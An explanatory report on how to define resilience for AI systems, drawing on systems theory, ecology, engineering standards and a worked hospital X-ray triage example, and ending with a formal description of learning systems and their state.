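# Defining resilience for AI systems with systems theory

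## What resilience means in systems theory and in AI

Resilience is a system's ability to keep or regain its function when something disturbs it. Ecologists, engineers and psychologists have used the word for decades, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. An AI system is a model together with the data pipelines, software, hardware and people that make it work. Some of its parts learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules programmers wrote. That behaviour can become outdated as the world changes, attackers can corrupt it, and engineers can change it by retraining. Systems theory studies how interacting parts behave together over time. Its terms are general enough to describe all of this because they apply to any kind of part, from trees to processors.

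### A house with a thermostat

A *system* is whatever set of interacting parts someone chooses to study. In the example of a heated house in winter, the parts are the rooms, boiler, pipes and thermostat. The weather is outside the system, in its environment. Someone who cares about fuel bills might also include the occupants in the system.

The *state* of the system is the information about it at one moment that, together with later inputs, determines what it does next. For a heated room, the state has to include whether the boiler is running as well as the temperature, because a room at 18 degrees will get warmer with the boiler on and colder with it off.

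A *disturbance* is a change inside or outside the system that can lower its performance, such as an open window in January, a worn pump, or a child turning the dial. *Performance* is how well the system does its job, so someone has to specify the job, such as keeping the living room at 20 degrees. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. A real thermostat switches the boiler on and off to keep the room within a narrow temperature band, but we can treat 20 degrees as the equilibrium.

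If someone opens the window for ten minutes, the room cools to 16 degrees, then warms up again once the window is shut. We can measure how long this recovery takes, and how far the house can cool and still recover. If the window stays open through a night of hard frost, the water in the heating pipes may freeze. The boiler can then no longer circulate it, and shutting the window does not help. The house settles near the outdoor temperature, which is also an equilibrium, though not a useful one, and stays there until the weather turns or someone thaws the pipes. A house with a powerful boiler and badly exposed pipes recovers quickly from small disturbances, but a frost can easily disable its heating.

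### Holling's two notions

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) criticized ecology for inheriting from physics the habit of studying systems near equilibrium. He granted that this approach suits a device that does specific tasks in a narrow range of predictable conditions. But he thought that if a system keeps facing unexpected conditions, whether it stays constant matters less than whether it persists.

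He therefore separated two properties. *Stability* was the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returned faster and fluctuated less was more stable. *Resilience* measured how much change a system could absorb and still persist, with the relationships among its parts intact. This drew on the idea of a domain of attraction, a region of states within which a system keeps to one regular pattern of behaviour. When the system crosses the boundary of that region, its behaviour changes abruptly.

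One of his cases was a small crater lake in Italy. From the last glacial period until Roman times, its waters stayed poor in nutrients despite large changes in the surrounding land, which went from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia. The road slightly altered the flow of water, and this small change was enough to shift the lake quickly into a different condition.

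Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the fir forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare in between. When several dry years coincide with a mature forest, the budworm escapes control by its predators and kills most of the mature fir. It spares much of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. As the trees die, the insect population falls, the predators regain control and young fir grows back. The forest is far from constant, but these crashes keep all of its species there, and Holling called it highly unstable and, because of that, enormously resilient. The evidence is historical, not experimental, but he also cited broader support from an analysis of thirty years of records on Canada's major forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely and survived the extremes,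 while those in mild climates were steadier and coped worse with an unusual year.

More than two decades later, Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the pair the names that stuck. *Engineering resilience* is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and speed of return to it, roughly what he had earlier called stability. *Ecological resilience* is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it flips into another regime, where different variables and processes control its behaviour. (The renaming can trip up a reader who comes to the 1996 chapter from the 1973 paper, because the word "resilience" now covers the very property he had first contrasted with it.)

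Holling pictured the system as a ball on a landscape. If the landscape is a single bowl, the ball always rolls back, and we can measure only how firmly it resists a push and how fast it returns. If there are several hollows separated by ridges, it matters how hard a push it takes to send the ball over a ridge. The choice between the two notions of resilience therefore depends on a factual question: whether the system has more than one stable state. Holling thought engineers tended to assume only one, or to design as if they could keep the system from reaching the others.

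The two can also conflict, with ecological resilience falling while engineering resilience looks excellent. Holling drew this lesson from the grasslands of east and south Africa. Herds of wild grazers used to graze there in intense bursts, and the land recovered in between. This kept a balance between productive grasses that suffer in drought and deep-rooted grasses that survive it. Ranchers replaced the bursts with a steady, moderate number of cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more, until a drought came that it could no longer absorb and woody shrubs replaced the grass.

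Holling looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which flourish while holding their body temperature in a narrow band close to the lethal limit. Tight control does narrow the range of internal temperatures they can survive, to about 20 degrees by his figures, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals. They flourish despite this because five different, overlapping mechanisms regulate their temperature, none of them especially efficient. Holling still concluded that less variability "inevitably" means less resilience in whatever part is under control. Three groups of animals and a handful of managed ecosystems are thin evidence for so general a claim. A weaker claim is well supported and is enough for this report: steady performance in ordinary conditions is poor evidence of how much disturbance a system can take.

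### From forests to computers

The French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie brought the idea into computing. In *Resilience*, a set of lecture slides, Laprie (2007) quoted Holling's definition and then defined resilience for computers as "the persistence of dependability when facing evolutionary changes". He soon dropped the word "evolutionary", and people cite the shorter version. Dependability here means the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. It includes availability, reliability, safety, confidentiality, integrity and maintainability.

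The key word in that definition is "changes". In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie classified changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), by predictability (foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen) and by timescale (from seconds to years). A planned software update is a foreseen change, while a new type of attack may be an unforeseen one. He complained that people in computing had for thirty years used "resilient" mostly as a synonym for "fault-tolerant", meaning able to deliver correct service despite faults, and that the word had recently become a buzzword. His definition extends tolerance of faults to tolerance of change. This is useful for AI because a model's answers can get worse when customers start to phrase their requests differently, even though no part of the system has broken.

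Laprie's definition also differs from Holling's in requiring a standard of acceptable service. Persistence is all one can ask of a forest, which has no job to do, but a computer has users, so Laprie's definition makes sense only once someone has said what service they need and how much failure is too much. A dependable system may still fail, provided its failures are not unacceptably frequent or severe. Without such a standard, the house with frozen pipes would count as resilient because its condition persists.

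*The story of resilience, Part 1* (2022), by Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute that works on safe AI, builds on the work of both men and emphasises adaptation. Its example is an ant colony in a new habitat, which survives by changing its structure and behaviour when keeping the old ones would kill it. The paper therefore defines resilience as optimising usefulness in uncertain contexts while preserving safety. This definition captures adaptation well but doesn't mention a system that fails and then recovers.

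Resilience engineering, a separate field, grew out of safety engineering around the end of the twentieth century (Baxter, *Resilience Engineering*). Its researchers study places such as cockpits, operating theatres and power plants, where things often keep working because people find ways around problems. Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, proposed a working definition in which a resilient system can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, and so keep performing as required. Adjusting before a disturbance requires anticipation, which the picture of a ball rolling back into its hollow leaves out.

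*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts competing uses of the word "resilience" into four groups. Some writers use it to mean rebound to equilibrium, and others use it to mean robustness. A third group means what Woods calls graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to its limits. The fourth means architectures that can keep adapting over the long run as conditions change.

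Researchers still disagree about what resilience means, though they may disagree less than it seems. In *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026) reviewed 88 review papers and found 484 ways of conceiving resilience in systems that mix people and technology. They did not search for supposed synonyms such as "robustness", because that would have assumed that the terms mean the same thing. Most of the 484 combined the same four ingredients: something good, something bad that happens, actions, and constraints on those actions. Vert and Sharpanskykh read this as a large hidden consensus, but it may only be a consensus about the form of a definition. Both of Holling's notions fit that form, yet the budworm forest is resilient under one and not under the other.

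### What people mean by "AI resilience"

The meanings of resilience vary even more in AI. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, a feature from September 2026, drew on the views of more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree. Backup teams used the term to mean restoring a system after an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, had deleted or corrupted something. Security teams meant treating each agent as a new kind of identity to control. Governance staff meant having proof to show regulators, and infrastructure staff meant not being dependent on a single model's outages and prices. Many of the people ITPro quotes work for companies that sell security or recovery products, so some of the disagreement may reflect what those companies sell. The experts came closest to agreeing on a shift from trying to stop every failure to being able to act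 when one happens.

Much of the confusion about resilience comes from differences over what is supposed to keep working. In some uses, it is society. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026), the American policy research organisation, wants resilience to be the central goal of public policy on AI, by which it means the ability to withstand shocks from the technology, adapt and recover. ITPro reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", which also refers to society. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) falls between the resilience of society and that of AI systems, because it concerns American critical infrastructure that increasingly runs on AI.

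In the other family, resilience means that the AI system itself keeps working, which is also the subject of the 2023 account by Moskalenko and colleagues. An AI system and the people or organizations around it can differ in resilience. A hospital that keeps paper records and trained staff in reserve can keep running when a very fragile AI system collapses. And an AI system that is hard to disrupt makes everyone else worse off if criminals are running it.

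Researchers who write about AI systems also define resilience differently. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), on AI spread across many small devices, defines it as keeping critical functions going, with limited loss of performance, under both accidents and attacks. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) defines a resilient AI system as one that stays within its validated envelope, meaning the conditions and behaviour for which it has been checked. A drone whose vision model fails in fog for ten seconds and then recovers could meet the first definition, if the loss of performance was small enough, but it does not meet the second. The second definition is closer to what most engineers would call robustness.

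*Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts the broad definition of resilience as withstanding, adapting and recovering, but one of its measures shows how easily a definition can be distorted when it is turned into a number. It lists the percentage of all multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers by itself from an early error or ambiguity, which, taken literally, gives a score of zero to an agent that never needs to recover.

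Resilience is distinct from robustness and security. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably during a disturbance, while resilience also includes recovering acceptable performance after losing it. Security emphasises prevention and protection, as *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) puts it, while resilience is about continuity and recovery after a defence fails.

Data shape the behaviour of systems that learn, so their performance can collapse with every part intact, and the retraining that repairs it changes the system itself. The collapse may also be hard to detect. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that financial firms' controls are designed to detect outages, while an AI service can answer every request on time and still answer wrongly. Fraunhofer IKS warns that engineers cannot control adaptation when training embeds it inside a neural network. In one version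 of Holling's landscape picture, the system reshapes its own hills and hollows as it changes, until a push that once had no effect is enough to tip it. A retrained model may likewise regain its old accuracy but be easier to disrupt than before.

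## What a definition of AI resilience should include

A definition of AI resilience is useful if two people who apply it to the same records of a system's behaviour will agree on whether the system is resilient. No current definition quite meets this standard, but together they contain most of what such a definition needs.

### The 2023 review

Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues complained in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that most researchers used the term "resilience" too narrowly when writing about AI. Some meant only robustness to adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates a model or its data to make it fail. Others meant only robustness to hardware faults, such as flipped bits in the memory that holds a neural network's weights. The review seems to have swapped its references for these two, since the paper it cites for attacks has "Error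 Resilient" in its title and the one it cites for faults is about adversarial patches. Two more papers measured how much damage a network could absorb but ignored how fast it recovered. Another, on concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outputs, compared only speeds of recovery.

Moskalenko and colleagues ask for five abilities instead: a resilient system is robust, detects disturbances, degrades gracefully (moves in a controlled way to reduced but still useful function), recovers its performance quickly, and improves under the influence of disturbances. This list is the closest the review comes to a definition. It resolves the complaint, since a network that only resists damage no longer qualifies as resilient. But it includes no sizes or times, so we can't use it to judge whether a network that took a week to recover did so "quickly".

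The review then divides the operation of a resilient AI system into seven phases. In disturbance forecast, the system picks up early symptoms and prepares for known types of disturbance. In degradation prevention, it absorbs as much of the disturbance as possible. In disturbance detection, it identifies what it could not absorb, so that in the response phase it can shift resources or prioritize the most important decisions. The last three phases are recovery of the original performance, adaptation to the disturbance, and evolution, a search for changes in architecture and parameters that better suit the system to new conditions and tasks. This order of events is helpful, but a system can go through all seven phases and still perform poorly in them.

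The review also lists ten principles: proactivity, diversity, redundancy, fault tolerance, adversarial robustness, defence in depth, graceful degradation, adaptability, the plasticity-stability trade-off and evaluability. Most are advice on how to build a system. Diversity, for example, means building several versions of a component from different architectures or samples of data and combining their outputs by vote, which makes the system harder to attack but more expensive to develop. The plasticity-stability trade-off exists because a network that learns new things quickly tends to overwrite old ones. "Evaluability" is probably a slip for "evolvability", because the review explains it as the possibility of changing the system's structure to make it less vulnerable. An engineer could follow all ten principles and still build a system that collapses, so they can't serve as a definition either.

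Moskalenko and colleagues write that ten properties can characterize a resilient AI system: ability to recover, rapidity, resourcefulness, reliability, robustness, security, high confidence, maintainability, survivability and performance. They add that these should be "self-explanatory from their names" or from earlier passages. The review explains a few of them later, when it discusses indicators, but never explains "high confidence". The list doesn't distinguish resilience from robustness, security and reliability, because it includes all three without defining their limits. Suppose a system is robust, secure and reliable but, on the rare occasions when it fails, stays down for a month. We can't tell whether that system is resilient, because the list doesn't specify whether a system needs all ten properties or how much of each. The list also fits poorly with the five abilities, since three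 of them (detection, graceful degradation and improvement) don't appear in it by name.

In the abstract of their February 2023 preprint, Moskalenko and colleagues promised "a formalized definition of resilience". The journal version came out less than five weeks later without that phrase, which made the abstract more accurate, because the paper presents a taxonomy rather than a formal definition. The taxonomy is still useful as a map of what can go wrong with an AI system and what engineers can do about it. The paper's formulas are for measuring and verifying resilience once someone has decided what the word means.

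### How other bodies word it

We can compare the alternatives by asking whether the system in an imaginary case is resilient under each. A hospital uses a model to pick out urgent chest X-rays so that radiologists read those first. The model normally catches 95 of every 100 urgent cases, and the hospital requires 90. Then a new scanner arrives, its images look slightly different, and the figure falls to 80. Nobody notices for nine days, until a radiologist complains. Staff go back to reading X-rays in order of arrival, and engineers retrain the model. On day 20 it is back in use and catching 94 of every 100 urgent cases.

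Moskalenko and colleagues took four stages (preparation, absorption, recovery and adaptation) from the US National Research Council's *Disaster Resilience* (2012), a National Academies report on floods, storms and other disasters. The report defines resilience as the ability to "prepare and plan for, absorb, recover from ...", which reads more like a list of abilities than a sequence. The boxed definition just below that text has "or" instead of "and" before "more successfully". A hospital that recovered without having prepared would count as resilient only under the boxed version. The report's summary uses "and", so the "or" may be an accident. The definition also doesn't specify what "more successfully" is compared with, though presumably it means more successfully than last time.

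The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) defines resilience as the ability of an engineered system "to provide required capability when facing adversity". Adversity means any disturbance, malicious or accidental, expected or not. Whether the hospital's system was resilient depends on what was "required". The system failed if the hospital requires 90 at every moment, but passed if the hospital tolerates a three-week lapse. INCOSE thus leaves the decision to whoever writes the requirement, which seems right, but its definition doesn't help them decide what to require.

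ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published their first standard on systems resilience concepts, ISO/IEC 9837, in June 2026. The introduction to the standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2026), describes resilience broadly as the capabilities of systems "to avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity". INCOSE names the same three capabilities as the fundamental objectives of resilience. The standard covers systems and software in general. The hospital's result again depends on numbers that someone else has to supply.

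Only the American standards agency NIST writes about AI in particular, and it offers more than one wording. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, a system is resilient if it can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use". Another wording asks systems to "maintain their functions and structure in the face of internal and external change", with a safe and controlled decline in service where one can't be avoided. A paragraph later, resilience is "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". The hospital's model did not withstand the new scanner, but it did return to normal. So it fails on "withstand" and passes on "return", unless we take "unexpected" seriously. The hospital had presumably ordered the scanner months before, and the change surprised only the people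 who looked after the model. It would be odd if better communication between departments turned the same failure into something outside the scope of resilience. (NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may not last.)

INCOSE and NIST also differ over structure. INCOSE states that resilience concerns the required capability and not necessarily the system's architecture or composition, while one of NIST's definitions requires a system to keep its structure as well as its functions. NIST adapted its text from an ISO/IEC technical specification, but almost the same words appear in Moskalenko and colleagues' summary of a 2005 article by Allenby and Fink on secure and resilient societies. A society that kept its functions by replacing its institutions might well have lost something. It is harder to see what a hospital loses when engineers restore correct X-ray readings by replacing a network's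 weights or the whole network. INCOSE's version suits AI better because retraining is one of the main ways to repair a learning system.

### Whether preparation counts

*System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes two perspectives on what counts as resilience. The reactive perspective includes only what a system does after it meets adversity, while the proactive perspective also includes what happens beforehand. INCOSE's working group wants both perspectives included.

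The practical case for preparation is strong. The National Research Council cites an estimate that each dollar spent in advance on earthquakes, wind and flooding saved about four dollars in later damage. It adds that plans for one kind of disaster can help with another, citing planning for a nuclear accident in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Similarly, engineers can restore last month's AI model only if someone kept a copy, and they can check a retrained one only if they have correctly labelled images from the new scanner. *Trustworthy Edge AI* includes anticipation in what distinguishes resilience from fault tolerance, which deals with failure modes that designers have specified in advance. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), on groups of people or machines that act together, includes both "anticipate" and "prepare for" in its formal definition, along with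 resisting, recovering and transforming.

But all of this shows that preparation helps a system to be resilient, not that preparation is part of resilience. Suppose a second hospital had the same model, the same dip and the same recovery on day 20, but also had a 200-page contingency plan that nobody opened. The plan would not make it more resilient than the first. Brtis and colleagues themselves distinguish fundamental objectives, which are worth having for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve the fundamental ones. They classify anticipation as a means objective.

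Researchers who include preparation in their definition of resilience also tend not to measure it directly. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, define AI resilience as the ability to prepare for, adapt to and recover rapidly from disturbances. To test AI agents that help run a simulated power grid, they corrupt the readings the agents receive but leave the grid itself unchanged. Their resilience measures depend on how far and for how long an agent's reward falls below that of an undisturbed agent. None of these measures scores preparation directly, but an agent whose training prepared it well has a smaller or shorter drop in reward. This seems to be the right way to give credit for preparation.

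Sources disagree about whether resilience includes avoiding adversity. Brtis and colleagues count avoidance as a fundamental objective, alongside withstanding and recovering, while NIST puts it under security. It is cleaner to define resilience by what happens once a disturbance reaches the system, and to treat the chance of that as a separate matter. INCOSE's definition refers to capability "when facing adversity", and a system that has avoided adversity isn't facing any. If nobody outside the hospital can send images to the model, many attacks will never happen, but that doesn't show what the model does when one gets through. The argument for including avoidance is that the hospital cares about total harm, however it comes about. If Brtis and colleagues had to choose a single metric, it would be the expected availability of the required capability, with each scenario weighted by its probability,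 and avoidance can improve that figure. A manager could sensibly want this figure, but if it defined resilience, a system would become more resilient whenever attackers lost interest in it.

Preparation still matters under this approach. Its cost should count as part of the cost of recovery, because a recovery that depended on an expensive standby system was not cheap. For disturbances that no one has been able to test, a system's preparations may also be the only evidence of how it would cope.

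### Whether the system has to detect the disturbance

Moskalenko and colleagues include detection among their five abilities, arguing that a system can't choose the best response to a disturbance it hasn't identified. Experiments support this. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tested agents built on large language models by making their software tools malfunction. The agents usually noticed brief, obvious failures and dealt with them efficiently. As the faults became harder to spot, ending with tools that persistently returned plausible but wrong results, recovery rates fell at every step and the agents wasted more and more tool calls.

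Part of that decline may be unrelated to detection, because the hardest faults were persistent as well as deceptive, and a persistent fault is harder to work around, even after an agent has detected it. A second result in the same work is easier to interpret. Agents recovered more often, using fewer resources, when their instructions warned that something might go wrong. The warning didn't fix any faults, so the improvement presumably came from the agents watching for problems.

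Even so, some systems cope with disturbances without detecting them. The review by Moskalenko and colleagues describes fault masking, in which a network's design automatically cancels the effect of a few corrupted weights. An ensemble of models can outvote a damaged member without anyone identifying which one is damaged. A company that retrains its model every Sunday will recover from some kinds of drift without knowing that the model had drifted. A definition that required detection would exclude all three, however well they kept working.

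Detectors also make mistakes. Some compare the distribution of recent data with that of older data, and raise an alarm at changes that may not harm the model's performance. Others watch for a rise in errors, which requires having the correct answers quickly. That isn't always possible; the hospital might not find out for weeks which patients had been urgent. Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that detection of concept drift is not reliable enough in the presence of noise, attacks or faults. A definition that required detection would make resilience depend on one of the weaker tools available.

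There is precedent for defining resilience without requiring the system to register a fault. *Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) gives a mathematical definition for automata, which are simplified models of machines that move from state to state as timed events occur. The definition starts from a set of faulty events and a set of recovery points. Roughly, the machine is resilient if, after any fault and enough further events, it reaches a state where everything it can do next is also possible from some state that a fault-free run could have reached. The two runs must also have looked the same to an outside observer up to that point.

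Measuring recovery time from the start of the disturbance keeps most of the benefit of requiring detection. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) measures it from the moment a tool fails to the moment the agent resumes correct work, and treats separately whether the system can tell that it has failed. By this measure, the hospital took 20 days to recover, including the nine in which nobody noticed anything. Measured from the radiologist's complaint, recovery took only 11 days, and it would have looked faster still if nobody had noticed the problem until day 19. Counting from the disturbance means that poor detection counts against a system exactly as much as it delays recovery, and a system that can recover without detection loses nothing. The evaluator, rather than the system, must work out afterwards when the disturbance began.

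### Whether it has to come back better

Many sources include improvement in resilience. Moskalenko and colleagues say a resilient system should improve under disturbance and then evolve, the National Research Council says it should adapt more successfully, and *Defining AI Agents* describes adaptation as a reinforcement effect in which a system learns to prepare for future disruptions. Improvement matters because the hospital will one day buy another scanner, and if it has learned nothing from the first time, it could lose another 20 days.

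When drift has changed the right answers, a model that returns to exactly its earlier state will still give wrong ones. It has to change in order to recover, so one might conclude that adaptation is part of recovery.

I think this argument runs together two kinds of change.

Adaptation can restore a system's function or leave the system better able to cope with the next disturbance. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) describes the first kind. When a base station fails, an adaptable network reroutes traffic and reallocates resources to restore coverage. If another station fails a year later, the network may need just as much effort to recover. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) distinguishes resilience from robustness by whether a system reorganizes, which it can do without improving. A definition that requires recovery already covers the changes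 needed for it, so only lasting improvement would be an additional requirement.

That demand carries risks, because a system that learns from disturbances can learn the wrong thing. Moskalenko and colleagues describe attackers who feed a continually learning model false data that imitates concept drift, so that it adapts to a change that never happened. They report that existing drift detectors can't distinguish this fake drift from real drift. Improving a system in one respect can also weaken it in another. They cite one study in which training against adversarial attacks made networks more robust to noisy data but less tolerant of hardware faults, and another in which adapting a model to new, unlabelled data made it more vulnerable to attacks. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that changes only after new checks, with a tested replacement ready.

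Improvement is also hard to observe, because showing it takes at least two comparable disturbances. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), on agents that turn language-based reasoning into physical actions, starts from Woods's four concepts of resilience, but its metrics cover rebound, stability and graceful extensibility and omit sustained adaptability. *Defining AI Agents* lists an "adaptability delta", an agent's performance with a few examples minus its performance with none. This measure doesn't involve a disturbance, and an agent that already does well without examples can score only a small gain. Improvement is therefore better as an optional clause, for systems whose owners want it and can say what should improve.

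### A checklist

A claim that an AI system is resilient should state six things, and may add a seventh.

1. The boundary, meaning which software, data, machines and people count as part of the system. In the hospital, a radiologist noticed the problem and engineers fixed it. If the system is only the model, it never recovered by itself. INCOSE allows people to be part of an engineered system, whereas one of the older definitions in the 2023 review requires a system to perceive and respond to trouble autonomously.

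2. The function, with a measure and a required level. A system can keep up one job while another collapses. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which tests people who receive bad advice from AI, makes the same point about its participants: someone can be resilient in one task and vulnerable in another. It therefore ties every result to a protected function, a set challenge and a period of observation.

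3. The class of disturbances, by kind and size. Nothing survives everything, and nobody could test a claim that it did. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) suggests an objection, since it holds that resilience is precisely about events no one foresaw. A partial answer is to describe disturbances by their effects. "Anything that corrupts up to a tenth of the images" includes causes that nobody has thought of yet. Events with unforeseen effects remain outside the claim, and it is better to admit this than to imply otherwise.

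4. The tolerated loss, meaning how far the function may fall in the meantime. Without a floor, a model that misses every urgent case for a day is as good as one that misses a few more than usual. The definition quoted in *Trustworthy Edge AI* rules out "unacceptable degradation" but leaves open what is acceptable.

5. The recovery time, counted from the disturbance. Almost anything recovers eventually. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing* estimates that a common type of AI agent takes 1 to 2.5 seconds to get past a failed tool, which is nothing in a radiology department and far too long in a car's brakes.

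6. The resource limit, in money, labour, computing or data. Moskalenko and colleagues point out that with infinite resources recovery time would in theory approach zero, though in practice some minimum remains. A recovery time therefore means little without a budget. Small costs also add up: for a firm that runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, with an assumed 5% of them hitting a failed tool, the same estimate comes to about 2,000 extra calls to the language model every day. Brtis and colleagues use the term "affordable resilience" for a balance between cost and resilience over a system's whole life.

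7. Adaptation, if wanted: what should go better next time, by how much, and which other abilities must not get worse as a result. It is optional because a system that reliably returns to acceptable service has done what most users need.

Haimes's 2009 definition of resilience, as summarized by Moskalenko and colleagues, already covers items 4 to 6. It requires a system to withstand a major disturbance within acceptable degradation and recover within an acceptable time at balanced cost and risk. The definition gives no numbers, but Brtis and colleagues provide a template for stating them, a long sentence with slots for the system, the adversity, the stress it causes, the capability, the timeframe, the constraints and the target.

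A simplified version for the hospital might read as follows. The triage system, including the staff who monitor and retrain it, shall catch at least 90 of every 100 urgent chest X-rays. If a change of scanner or settings alters the images, the figure may fall as low as 75, but shall return to 90 within seven days of the first altered image, using no more than 500 newly labelled scans. The optional clause could add that after a second change of the same kind, the figure shall return to 90 within three days, with no loss of accuracy on images from the old scanner. By this standard, the system in the example was not resilient because it took 20 days to recover, even though it stayed above 75 while it was running.

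## Describing an AI system and its boundary

Describing what is inside an AI system requires listing its parts and how they connect. Systems theory has a simple notation for this, which can be used to answer some questions about resilience before running any tests.

### Systems as relations

The systems theorists Mihajlo Mesarovic and Yasuhiko Takahara defined a system as a relation on sets. Choose a set for each quantity of interest and call them V₁, V₂ and so on. Their Cartesian product, V₁ × V₂ × …, contains every conceivable combination of one element from each set. The system S consists of the combinations that can really occur:

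S ⊂ V₁ × V₂ × …

For the house with a thermostat, the sets could be outdoor temperatures, dial settings and room temperatures. With frost outside and the dial at 20, S includes a room temperature of 20 degrees but not 35.

If we group the sets into inputs X and outputs Y, the system becomes S ⊂ X × Y. When every input goes with exactly one output, S is a function, written S: X → Y. The house is not yet a function, because the same frost and dial setting can go with a room at 16 degrees just after someone has shut the window, or at 20 degrees an hour later. Adding the state to the inputs turns the relation into a function.

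Cody and Beling concede in *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (2021) that a definition this general can't prove much by itself. It is still useful because anyone who uses it has to name every set and say which sets depend on which others.

### The parts of a learning system

Cody and Beling wanted to describe transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned in one setting to do better in another. They first had to say what a learning system is, and they made it a relation on six sets:

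- X, the inputs, such as X-ray images.
- Y, the outputs, such as "urgent" and "routine".
- D, the data. One dataset, d, is a collection of inputs paired with their correct outputs.
- Θ (capital theta), the parameters. One setting of them, θ, is the list of numbers that training chooses. In a neural network these are the weights.
- A, the algorithm, which turns a dataset into parameters. In symbols, A: D → Θ.
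- H, the hypotheses, meaning the rules the system could end up using. Given parameters and an input, H produces an output, so H: Θ × X → Y.

This system relates a dataset d, an input x and an output y exactly when A maps d to some θ and H, using that θ, maps x to y. Learning is therefore a chain of two systems, with only θ passing from the first to the second. Cody and Beling call the first, which runs A, the inductive system and the second, which runs H, the functional system.

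(The paper's notation slips slightly here. It writes D as a subset of X × Y, which would make each element of D a single example, while A needs a whole dataset. The paper's own illustration, a drone that turns sensor readings into flight paths, has D consist of *sets* of examples, and that reading works.)

A fuller version of the definition opens up the algorithm. A goal relation, G, gives a score to each pairing of data and parameters, and a seeking relation, E, uses the scores to select parameters. The most familiar case is empirical risk minimisation, where G is the average error over the n examples in the dataset,

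G(d, θ) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, H(θ, x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, H(θ, xₙ))],

and E picks the θ with the lowest score. L is the loss, a number for how wrong one answer is.

### A classifier with one parameter

Suppose a toy version of the hospital's model takes one number from each X-ray, the percentage of the lung area that looks cloudy. So X is the range from 0 to 100, and Y contains "urgent" and "routine". H marks an X-ray as urgent if its reading is at least θ, and θ can be 30, 50 or 70. The dataset has six X-rays, and radiologists labelled those with readings of 20, 30 and 40 as routine and those with 60, 70 and 80 as urgent.

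The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A threshold of 30 wrongly marks two routine X-rays as urgent, so its score is 2/6. A threshold of 70 misses one urgent X-ray, so its score is 1/6. A threshold of 50 gives no wrong answers, so A selects 50. H then marks a new X-ray with a reading of 65 as urgent.

Now the hospital buys a scanner that lowers every reading by 20. An urgent patient who would have scored 60 scores 40, and the model misses her. The data, algorithm, parameter and rule have not changed.

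At another hospital, which still has the old scanner, someone mistypes the threshold as 70. That model misses the same patient, and the two hospitals would always flag the same people, because the new scanner's readings are 20 lower and so reach 50 exactly when the old scanner's would reach 70. The two faults need different repairs, however. Reloading a saved copy of the threshold corrects the typing error but not the errors caused by the new scanner. Correcting those requires new data, in this case six X-rays from the new scanner, with readings of 0, 10 and 20 labelled routine and 40, 50 and 60 labelled urgent. From these, A selects a threshold of 30, and the errors disappear.

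Someone who knows only which patients the model flags can discover that it is failing, but can't tell which repair would work. *Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems* (Cody, 2021) distinguishes three levels of description that help explain why. The elementary level covers only data, inputs and outputs, and supports little beyond looking for correlations between them. The cascade level adds the algorithm, parameters and hypotheses, so we could see that the threshold has moved at one hospital but not the other. The goal-seeking level adds G and E. A hospital that rents its model from a supplier may have only an elementary description, or less than that if the supplier won't describe the training data. It can still measure how far performance fell and how long the dip lasted, but its case that the system will recover next time is weaker because it can't see what recovery depends on.

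### What belongs to the state

What has to go into the state depends on the kind of system.

A frozen model is one whose parameters nobody changes while it is in use. Our classifier's state is θ, which never varies in normal operation but still belongs on the list because faults can alter it. One flipped bit in memory can turn a stored 50 into 114, a threshold that no X-ray can reach. Training would never select 114, but a fault can produce it, so for questions about resilience Θ has to include every value the memory can hold.

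If a model is retrained, its state includes the dataset as well as the parameters θ. Two models with the same θ behave identically until the next retraining, but if one has a clean dataset and the other has a corrupted one, retraining will make them differ. For the same reason, the state also includes the training algorithm's settings and any saved copies of earlier parameters.

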